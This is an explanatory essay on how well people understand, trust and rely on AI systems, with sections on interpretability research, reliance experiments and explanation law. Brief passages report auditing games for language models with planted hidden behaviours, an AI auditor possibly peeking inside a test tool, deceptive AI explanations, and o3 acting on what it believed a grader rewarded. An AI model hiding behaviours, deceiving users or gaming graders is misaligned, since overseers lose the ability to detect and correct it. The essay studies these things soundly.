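The scoring is generous because it does not penalise the agent for nine wrong guesses, whereas an overseer given ten suspicions about a model would have to check them all. The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. Nobody knows which type a naturally faulty model would resemble.

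Before trusting such a score, a tester should check that the fault is present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to bring it out, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. The other six may still show their planted behaviours on other prompts, since AuditBench's own checks found the behaviours in its main set of models. But if a model behaves normally, a benchmark would wrongly count it as a mistake when an auditor finds no fault.

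Testers also have to hide the answer, which is harder with AI auditors because they can read the test's software. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had to find flaws planted in models that predict medical outcomes. It was allowed only to send the models inputs and read their outputs. The researchers put each flaw inside the tool that returned the outputs, and removed anything from the error messages that might reveal it. They also saved every request and used a program to flag attempts to look inside the tool instead of querying the model.

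Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because training a model on a single behaviour can leave clear traces in its internal workings. They may also be harder to find, because the people who planted them were trying to fool the auditors. So an auditor's success rate in an auditing game is most useful for comparing tools and auditors, and can't be used to predict how many faults the same auditor would find in future models.

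### Repairing and rebuilding

A person who finds a fault may still be unable to fix it. In a repair test, people predict what a change to the system will do, then make the change. At the lender, a programmer might predict that recording the real years of work will raise the self-employed applicant's score from 19 to 29 and leave every employee's score unchanged. The tester should also check other self-employed applicants' scores, because a quick fix that added ten points to all of them would produce the same two results.

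Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried such a repair on a language model in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where the model stores a fact. They scrambled its reading of a name, such as a landmark's, so that it no longer gave the right answer, then restored its internal values one place at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. The search pointed to certain middle layers. Changing the weights in one of these layers made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when they worded the prompt differently.

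This successful repair was poor evidence that the diagnosis was right. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that the search results were almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit. Researchers could often change a fact just as well in layers where the search had not located it.

Rebuilding a mechanism is more demanding than adjusting an existing one, because a person has to supply the workings. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) studied neurons that respond to curved lines in InceptionV1, an image-classifying network. They worked out how earlier layers combine short edges into curves, then wrote a small program to set the weights of an imitation without any training. The imitation's neurons responded to curves much as the originals did.

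Someone with only a vague idea of how the network detects curves could not have built this imitation. It is among the best evidence that anyone has understood part of a neural network, though the part is tiny and belongs to an image classifier from 2014. The imitation shows that the researchers' method *can* detect curves, but not that the original does nothing else. Researchers should therefore put a rebuilt part into the network in place of the original and see what changes.

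### A chip that plays Donkey Kong

It is hard to know whether a method of analyzing neural networks has produced understanding or just interesting patterns. The neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording had the same worry about methods for studying brains. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they tried some of those methods on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502, which was used in early Apple computers and Atari consoles in the 1970s. They simulated all 3,510 transistors while the chip ran three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

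One standard way to study a brain is to see what an animal can no longer do after damage to a particular area. Jonas and Kording removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Somewhat under half of the removals stopped all three games, and about as many made no difference. A few hundred stopped only one or two. The transistors carry out elementary steps of logic and arithmetic. If removing one stops only Donkey Kong, that game happened to need a step that the others didn't, so it would be wrong to call it a "Donkey Kong transistor".

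Other methods gave similar results. The activity of some transistors rose and fell with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, although those transistors had no direct role in producing it. A statistical method for finding the main patterns in the activity picked out real signals, including the chip's clock, but Jonas and Kording could tell that the clock was important only because they already knew how the chip worked. None of the methods revealed that the chip is organised into units that store numbers, add them and fetch instructions.

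The findings were all true, but someone who had memorised the list of removals would be much like the clerk who memorised the lender's decisions. Unlike an engineer with the circuit diagram, that person couldn't predict which removals would stop a fourth game, or repair a chip with a broken part by working out what the part was for.

The comparison with AI has limits. Engineers design a chip from separate units, whereas a neural network is produced by training. The study also used only three games and fairly simple versions of each method, and people who study neural networks can run many more kinds of experiment, as the work on curves shows. Still, a researcher who finds a neuron that is active whenever a model writes about loans is in roughly the same position as someone who has found a Donkey Kong transistor, and needs a further test before saying what the neuron does.

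### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

Sometimes people want to learn *from* a system. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach some of what it had learned to four grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess.

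The researchers first looked inside AlphaZero's network for patterns of activity that distinguished the line of play it chose from worse ones it had evaluated. They treated each pattern as a possible chess concept. They kept only patterns that were new and could be taught. A pattern counted as new if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than those of human players. To check whether it could be taught, they trained a weaker network on example positions and tested whether it improved on others.

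The grandmasters first solved puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, with no explanation in words, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often the second time. Four people is a very small group, and some of the gain could have come from practice with unusual positions.

Even if the gain is real, the grandmasters may have come to understand chess better rather than AlphaZero. Their score was the share of puzzles in which they chose the same move as AlphaZero, so this is nominally a prediction test. But AlphaZero's moves are nearly always good, so a player who learns something about chess will match them more often without knowing anything about the program. In the same way, an experienced loan officer can predict an accurate model's output by working out the right decision. Telling the two kinds of understanding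 apart would require positions in which AlphaZero plays badly, and the researchers chose puzzles in which its play was worth copying.

The opposite happened in the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. The training revealed that KataGo often fails to detect when a large ring of its own stones is in danger. The trained program plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned to exploit the weakness and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based opponent. He knew where the system would fail, which the grandmasters never had to learn about AlphaZero, but this knowledge would have been of little use against a competent human player.

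## Telling understanding apart from satisfaction and trust

Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) recall that DARPA set up its programme to help users better understand, trust and manage AI systems. Hoffman and colleagues describe how these goals might go together: good explanations satisfy users and help them form a good mental model, and this model leads to appropriate trust and better performance.

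They offered this chain as a hypothesis, and in *Measures for explainable AI* they call it "deficient" as a model of human psychology. Whether it holds still matters, because if it did, a researcher could use a short questionnaire about satisfaction or trust instead of the slower process of testing what people understand.

### A questionnaire about satisfaction

Hoffman and colleagues define *explanation satisfaction* as how far users feel that they understand the system. To measure it, they wrote a list of statements for people to agree or disagree with. The 2023 version has seven, each rated from 1 to 5. One is "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works seems complete," and others are about the explanation's detail and usefulness. They had 35 practitioners at a DARPA meeting judge which statements belonged on the list, and dropped one statement, about irrelevant details,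 that many found confusing.

The scale had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. This measure of reliability is close to 1 when people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others. The result is good, but it shows only that the statements measure something in common, which could be how well people understand the explanation or how much they like it.

The researchers also checked whether the scale distinguished good explanations from bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers rated explanations of topics such as cruise control and hurricane forecasting. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and bad ones 30. The paper reports an F statistic (a measure of how large a difference is compared with random variation) of 0.455, with a p-value below 0.08. But in a test of this size, an F of 0.455 gives a p-value of about 0.5. An F of 4.55 would give about 0.08, so the decimal point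 was probably misplaced. Even with that correction, the result would not be significant at the usual 5% level, though with so few raters the test could easily miss a real difference.

The bad explanations were also easy to spot because they were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements. A full, clear but false explanation would be a harder test. For example, the manager's story that self-employed people need an income of 40 because their earnings are less steady is short, complete and useful for an officer's goals, so it would probably score well on most of the seven statements. *Measures for explainable AI* notes that people may feel satisfied when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed.

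### The illusion of explanatory depth

People are often wrong about how well they understand things. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named one form of this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. People rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

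People probably overestimate how well they understand a thing partly because they can name its parts, and partly because they confuse knowing how to use it with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. A loan officer who can enter an application and read the score may therefore sincerely agree that they know how the system works.

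In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people who had received explanations from an AI system. Participants played private lenders on a loan website. A model combining 100 decision trees predicted each borrower's risk of default, and coloured cells showed how far each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the prediction. The colours came from Shapley values, which divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among those facts. Forty people took part while a researcher watched by video, and 107 took part alone online. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at each stage.

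| Stage | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | (not included) | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own account of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's output | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how well they had predicted | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online group feel that they understood more, but on average they answered only 2.66 of the eight prediction questions correctly. The supervised group averaged 2.85, and guessing would have averaged 1.86. The questions were fairly hard, since most required choosing among five ranges of risk. Nobody took the test without explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations helped people predict. But people's ratings of their own understanding fell a good deal once they saw their results. Similarly, the confidence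 of Hong and Roth's volunteers rose much more than their accuracy.

Writing an account lowered the supervised group's ratings but hardly affected those of the online group, who also spent less time on it. Only a score revealed the gaps in the online group's understanding. Someone who works alone and in a hurry may not discover such gaps by explaining the system to themselves.

Chatbots may strengthen the illusion of understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people feel they know what they could easily find out from a search engine or an AI, and that they may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one when they consider its source an authority.

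### Empty and misleading explanations

An explanation can also satisfy people without telling them anything. In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go first at a photocopier "because I have to make copies". Everyone at a photocopier has to make copies, but for a small favour this worked about as well as a real reason. Langer called such reasons *placebic*, after the placebo. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes the general finding that people notice when an explanation is missing, but may accept an empty one unless something prompts them to think about its content.

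Malin Eiband, one of the researchers in the loan-website study, had worked with colleagues on a small 2019 study that compared empty explanations with real ones in an app that recommended meals. The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones. A lender could exploit this with an empty explanation such as "We refused your application because our assessment found that it did not qualify."

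False explanations can do more harm. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) found that deceptive AI systems with explanations convinced people more than honest systems did, and could increase belief in misinformation. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) used a model for bail decisions to show that an explanation can mislead people even when it gets the system's outputs right.

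Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant such a model should use. The students firmly opposed using race and gender, and most of them favoured using earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two. Forty-one of the students saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

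| What the students saw | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender, time in jail and failures to appear | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these | 70% |
| An explanation with only time in jail and failures to appear | 88% |

All three explanations matched the model's decisions in at least 97% of test cases. An explanation can do this without mentioning race because other facts can predict race. Suppose a lender refuses everyone in some ethnic group, and all of them live in one district where nobody else lives. The explanation "It refuses people from that district" predicts every decision but omits the actual reason, which is ethnicity.

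With only about ten students in each group, the percentages are rough, but the gap between 9% and 88% is too wide to be due to chance. Anyone who believed the last explanation had good grounds to trust the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest letting people question the system instead of giving them a single explanation. When six other students could ask how the model treated defendants of different races or genders, only one trusted it.

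### Accepting wrong advice

Whether explanations improve people's decisions is a separate question from whether people like or trust them. In early studies, people who received AI advice with explanations usually did better than people working alone. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was nearly always much better at the task than the people were. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often improves their results, whether or not they understand it.

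Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam. Some saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that had influenced the AI.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. Together they were right 89% of the time when people saw only the confidence score and 88% when they also saw an explanation, so working together improved accuracy but adding explanations didn't improve it further. Explanations led people to accept more of the AI's recommendations whether they were right or wrong, which tended to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong.

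Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, highlighting its reasons raised people's accuracy by 5% compared with showing only its confidence. Most people could see these mistakes themselves, and Bansal and colleagues think this may have taught them to rely on the AI less.

On the law school questions, 63% of people who saw explanations written by an expert found the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence score. When the AI was unsure, the explanations included arguments for a second answer. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. A company that chose between these designs by asking users how useful they were would choose the explanations, even though they did not measurably improve accuracy.

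### Liking one explanation and doing better with another

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, compared people's preferences with their performance more directly. A simulated AI judged from photographs of meals whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients, and was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four photographs of meals it classed as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

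In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision. In another, people made their own judgments about the meals, and 65 of them had the AI's recommendations and explanations to help.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust when predicting the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Trust when judging the meals (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
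| Correct judgements when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's answers trusted it more when its explanations showed similar meals, while people who judged the meals themselves trusted it more when its explanations listed ingredients. But the people who judged the meals were also much worse at catching the AI's errors when they saw ingredients than when they saw similar meals. The differences in trust were small, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

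The prediction test scores did not show that one explanation would be better at helping people spot errors. This is a problem for prediction tests, although this one was easy because people saw the explanation for the meal they were asked about, along with its true fat content. A test that used new meals without explanations, like Hase and Bansal's, might have shown a difference between the two explanations. The house-price experiments suggest a more serious problem, since people there could predict a model well and still fail to correct its mistakes.

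Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to effort. People have to read the explanations to predict the AI, but they can judge a meal after only glancing at the recommendation. When 11 other people judged the meals while thinking aloud, eight preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as the people who predicted the AI had done. Thinking aloud probably made them study the explanations. An experiment that makes people concentrate may therefore be a poor guide to what they will do at work.

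Explanations did improve people's judgements in this study. People were right 74% of the time with explanations, 68% with only the AI's recommendations, and 46% without any help. But the AI alone was right 75% of the time, so here too people could have improved just by agreeing with it more often.

### Two measures of appropriate reliance

A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether users accepted more good advice or rejected more bad advice. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that separate these, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives their definitions. For both measures, the user decides alone, sees the system's advice, and then decides again.

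relative AI reliance = cases where the user switches to the right answer ÷ cases where the user was wrong and the system right

relative self-reliance = cases where the user keeps the right answer ÷ cases where the user was right and the system wrong

Suppose a loan officer and a system both judge 100 applications. In 20 of them, the officer is wrong and the system is right. The officer switches to the system's answer in 15 of these, so the relative AI reliance is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. In another 10, the officer is right and the system is wrong. The officer keeps the original decision in 4 of these, so the relative self-reliance is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) explains that only disagreements count because, when the officer and the system agree from the start, the final decision doesn't show whether the officer relied on the system.

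Suppose also that both are right about 65 of the other applications and both are wrong about the last five. The officer alone would get 75 right and the system alone 85.

| Behaviour | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the system | 0 | 1 | 75 |
| The officer above | 0.75 | 0.4 | 84 |
| The officer after a persuasive explanation | 0.9 | 0.2 | 85 |
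| Always follows the system | 1 | 0 | 85 |
| Always picks whoever is right | 1 | 1 | 95 |

With the persuasive explanation, the officer gets one more decision right but catches half as many of the system's errors. Researchers who reported only accuracy would count this as a success, even though it is a failure if the lender employs the officer to catch errors.

Experiments often find this kind of pattern. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review, reports that explanations changed relative AI reliance in Schemmer and colleagues' study but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that example-based explanations raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based ones, but lowered relative self-reliance by between 1% and 25% compared with no explanation. This drop need not conflict with the results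 on meals, where examples exposed errors better than a list of ingredients did, because that comparison was between two explanations.

The newest experiment, in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), had a similar result. People received advice based on several kinds of input, either as a single recommendation or broken down by kind. Adding explanations in words raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with the single recommendation and by 3.8 points with the detailed advice. But people overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against treating the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

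Designers could try to show explanations only when they are likely to help. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) builds on earlier findings that fluent explanations supporting an AI's answer cause over-reliance, and proposes giving them when a user's trust is low, to stop the user from dismissing good advice. This requires knowing how much the user trusts the system at that moment, and what people report is only a rough guide to what they do. Sun found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, which means self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

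The two reliance measures work only if people make an initial decision before they see the advice, and Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which deciding first was alone enough to make the final decisions more accurate. The measures may therefore overstate how carefully officers rely on the system's score in practice, since most would see the score before deciding. Raees and Papangelis add that researchers have done little to check whether such measures are valid across different kinds of work.

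### Trust without understanding

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that understanding a system's workings is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it, contrary to the assumption so far that people should understand a system before they trust it. Shen's examples are doctors, who trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and patients with a new pacemaker, who check their pulse by hand at first and gradually stop. Users care about whether the system will do what they want in future cases, and the best evidence of that is how it behaves on many inputs.

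On this view, explanations can make matters worse, because the user then has to decide whether to trust the explanation too. The law students who saw a misleading account of the bail model had this problem. They would have been safer testing the model itself on a few hundred cases, as long as someone thought to compare defendants who differed only in race.

There is also an argument that people will have to trust AI systems because explanation often fails. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, treat explaining as a search. The explainer tries one concept after another until it finds one that the listener already knows and can build on. In the simplest version of their model, the average number of attempts is:

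attempts = concepts the explainer knows ÷ (concepts they share + 1)

An explanation takes 4 attempts on average when 24 of 100 concepts are shared, but 20 when only 4 are shared. A busy doctor or applicant may sensibly give up before that many, even if both sides are honest and want to succeed. Among other simplifications, the model assumes that the listener always accepts an explanation once the explainer finds a shared concept, so real explanations should fail more often. Truong and colleagues call trust an inferior substitute, because people who merely trust an answer can't adapt it to a new problem or properly pass it on. They also worry that a language model's glib explanations may win trust now and lead people to ask for fewer explanations later.

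A track record can justify trust, as Shen argues, but only under conditions that Jacovi and Miller (2020) set out in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. The tested cases must resemble future ones, circumstances must not change much, and the test must measure what the user cares about.

The loan model was wrong about half of self-employed applicants and about 3% of everyone else, so it was right 92% of the time when one applicant in ten was self-employed. If a recession pushes many people into freelance work and that share rises to four in ten, the model's accuracy will drop to 78%, with about 220 errors in every 1,000 decisions. The lender could not have predicted this drop from the 92% figure alone.

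Shen could reply that the lender should have kept a separate record for the self-employed. That would have worked, and it requires no knowledge of how the model operates. But a record covers only the groups and conditions that somebody thought to check. If a new law reclassified delivery drivers as self-employed, someone who knew that the first lender's software writes a zero for every self-employed applicant could predict, before any drivers applied, that the software would erase their work histories.

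Changed conditions are a particular worry with language models because a model's expectations may change while its task stays the same. In the experiments on o3, whether the late version kept its promise depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded. A long record of kept promises under one belief would have been almost no help in predicting its behaviour under the other.

The medical examples also omit the role of experts. A patient may not understand a pacemaker, but the engineers who designed it do, and the patient can rely on their judgement. Jacovi and Miller accept expert opinion as a sound basis for other people's trust. Expert opinion provides less support for trust in large language models, because the companies that make them cannot explain most of what the models do.

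### When trust ought to fall

Suppose a loan officer trusts the first lender's scores and then gets an explanation that reveals the false zeros. The officer should then trust the scores of self-employed applicants much less and those of employees as much as before. The officer will give a lower rating on a questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole. A study that treated trust as the goal would therefore count the best explanation anyone at the lender has received as a failure.

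Jacovi and Miller therefore count distrust of an untrustworthy system among the proper aims of explanation. They call trust *warranted* if it comes from the system's ability to do what the user expects. Trust that comes from an attractive interface is unwarranted, even if the system happens to be good. They also argue that trust exists only where the user has something to lose, so asking people whether they trust a system with a trivial task doesn't measure trust. This is a reason to doubt the trust ratings for the photographs of meals, since participants lost nothing if an answer was wrong.

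Lower trust isn't a sign of understanding either. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied software agents that work from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Full explanations of what an agent had done reduced people's trust compared with no explanation, even though the system deserved their trust. The researchers suspect that the explanations were too long or complicated. Shorter answers that compared the agent's action with an alternative led to higher trust, although people didn't consistently prefer them. In Sun's study, people who used the underlying evidence in their decisions reported relying on the AI less, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more. Checking the evidence may have made people more cautious, or cautious people may have been more likely to check.

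Jacovi and Miller suggest testing whether trust is warranted by measuring it, changing the system's actual quality, and measuring it again. At the first lender, a tester could correct the false zeros for half of the officers and leave them in place for the rest. All the officers would then work for a month with the applicants' true work histories in front of them. Officers who understand the system should come to trust the scores of self-employed applicants more in the first group than in the second. If trust is the same in both groups, it comes from something other than the quality of the scores.

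## What the law says must be explained and understood

The law requires answers to some questions about AI systems. A lender that refuses a loan, for example, has to answer certain questions about the refusal, and a court or regulator can reject its answer. The laws differ in who must answer and to whom. They generally specify what an explanation should contain, but not how to check whether the person understood it.

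### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect them, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. They can also give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

The Court of Justice of the European Union gave an important judgment on what this information must include in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this wasn't enough for her to understand how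 the company had arrived at her score. But the Vienna authorities responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had done its duty, although it had told her nothing more.

CK went to court again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information the company had to give her. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this, the company would also have to provide the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

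There was good reason to want a check, because the score the company had sent CK showed very good credit, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford 10 euros a month.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, concisely and in a form she can understand. The judges reasoned that people can't properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. A company can't just hand over a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation, since neither is concise and intelligible. It also can't refuse to explain because the system is too complicated. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if their data had been different, which is a counterfactual explanation.

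The house-price experiments give some support to the judges' view of formulas, since people who saw all eight of a model's weights predicted its output less accurately than people who saw none. The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement. If the two results did differ, the company has to explain the difference to CK.

### The two refused applicants

Suppose the invented lender is in the EU and refuses applications automatically. The lender could tell the employee in a letter that it used income, missed payments and years in the current job, and that an income of 46 instead of 44, or one more year in the job, would have led to approval. This explanation is short and true, and the employee can understand it without the formula.

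A similar letter could mislead the self-employed applicant, because the software would still record zero after another year in the job. The lender would be describing its formula rather than the procedure it applied, so it could break the rule without knowing.

The applicant would do better to use a separate right under the GDPR, the right to see the data itself. The judges pointed out that people check the accuracy of their data through this right, not through the right to an explanation. The applicant may learn from the logic that years in the job matter, but needs the data to see the zero and demand a correction.

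If a loan officer really made the decision, both applicants would lose this right to an explanation, though not the right to see their data. They would probably keep the right to an explanation if the officer always followed the score. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

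Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret, and the judges found this blanket rule incompatible with the GDPR. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the scores on the expert's list. An authority that had the real formula could also check the company's explanation against it, but the judges did not order such a check.

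Even a counterfactual explanation reveals part of the method. The employee's letter shows that a year in the job counts as much as 2,000 euros of income, and a competitor who collected enough of these letters could reconstruct the lender's rule.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that evaluate people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*). The Act doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it may not cover the invented lender's formula. It would cover a loan model that learned from past data, such as one that gets half of self-employed applicants wrong.

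Article 13 requires a system's developer to give instructions to the organisation that uses it. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances in which it could cause harm and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups of people. The lender could learn about a problem with the self-employed from that last item, but only if the developer had checked the system's performance for them as a group.

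Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limitations, notice when something goes wrong, interpret its output correctly, and overrule or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. In Speith and colleagues' terms, the article covers recognizing, assessing and intervening. It doesn't require overseers to be able to explain an output to anyone else. The part about awareness is rather weak, because an officer may know that people over-rely on computers and still accept the next wrong score.

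Article 86 gives people harmed by a decision the right to ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. A refused loan applicant, for example, can ask the lender. Unlike the GDPR right, this one doesn't require the computer to have decided alone, so it can apply when an officer made the final decision with the score on the screen. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

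Lenders don't have to comply with most of this yet. In 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the group that includes credit scoring. According to *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13 and 14.

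It is doubtful whether a refused applicant can use Article 86 before December 2027. The article is in a different chapter from the postponed rules and was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But it covers only decisions that rest on high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed.

### Stating reasons in the United States

The US requirement that lenders give reasons for refusing credit is much older. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces it to 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Regulation B contains the details and applies whether a person or a computer made the decision.

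The reasons must be specific. According to the text quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach the required score, so "You scored 19 and needed 20" would be insufficient.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires lenders to give the actual reasons for a refusal, cite only factors they scored, and include every principal reason. Otherwise, a lender could give an innocent-looking reason for a refusal based on race, much like the misleading explanations of the bail model. The commentary adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant.

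The CFPB allows several ways of choosing the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or for all applicants, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose the invented lender's averages are as follows.

| | Income | Missed payments | Years in the job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employee | 22 | −4 | 1 | 19 |
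| The self-employed applicant | 19 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Average of applicants who only just passed | 19 | −2 | 3.5 | 20.5 |
| Average of all applicants | 27 | −2 | 3 | 28 |

Compared with applicants who only just passed, the employee falls furthest short on years in the job (2.5 points), then on missed payments (2 points), but is above their average on income. Compared with all applicants, the employee falls furthest short on income (5 points). Both methods are lawful, but a letter based on the first would lead with the employee's short time in the job and not mention income, while a letter based on the second would lead with income.

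The choice of method matters even more for the self-employed applicant. The first method gives length of employment as the only reason, which would surprise someone with ten years of work and probably prompt a complaint. The second method ranks income first, with a shortfall of 8 points, and length of employment second, with a shortfall of 3. If the lender reported only the largest shortfall, the letter would sound reasonable and the defect would stay hidden.

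Congress meant these notices to educate people. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) quotes the promise in the Act's legislative history that applicants will learn "where and how their credit status is deficient". Yet the commentary doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. A lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without stating that the period was too short. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) reports criticism that applicants can rarely act on these notices.

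The duty to state reasons remained in force in 2026, although in May 2025 the CFPB withdrew dozens of guidance documents, including two on how lenders that use complex algorithms should meet it. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the CFPB said it wanted to reduce the burden on companies and would limit its enforcement to what the law requires. It then amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. The three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special lending programmes, not the stating of reasons.

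Colorado's law will go further from 1 January 2027, when banks there must disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and give them a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). Colorado's Department of Law has since adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, 2026, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*). Of all these laws, Colorado's would make it easiest for the self-employed applicant to find the false zero, because the bank has to show the data without the applicant having to ask the right question.

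### The UK regulator's six types

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, has published a list of its own. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes six types of explanation:

- *rationale*: the reasons for the decision
- *responsibility*: who developed and manages the system, and whom to contact for a human review
- *data*: what data went into the decision, and how the system used it
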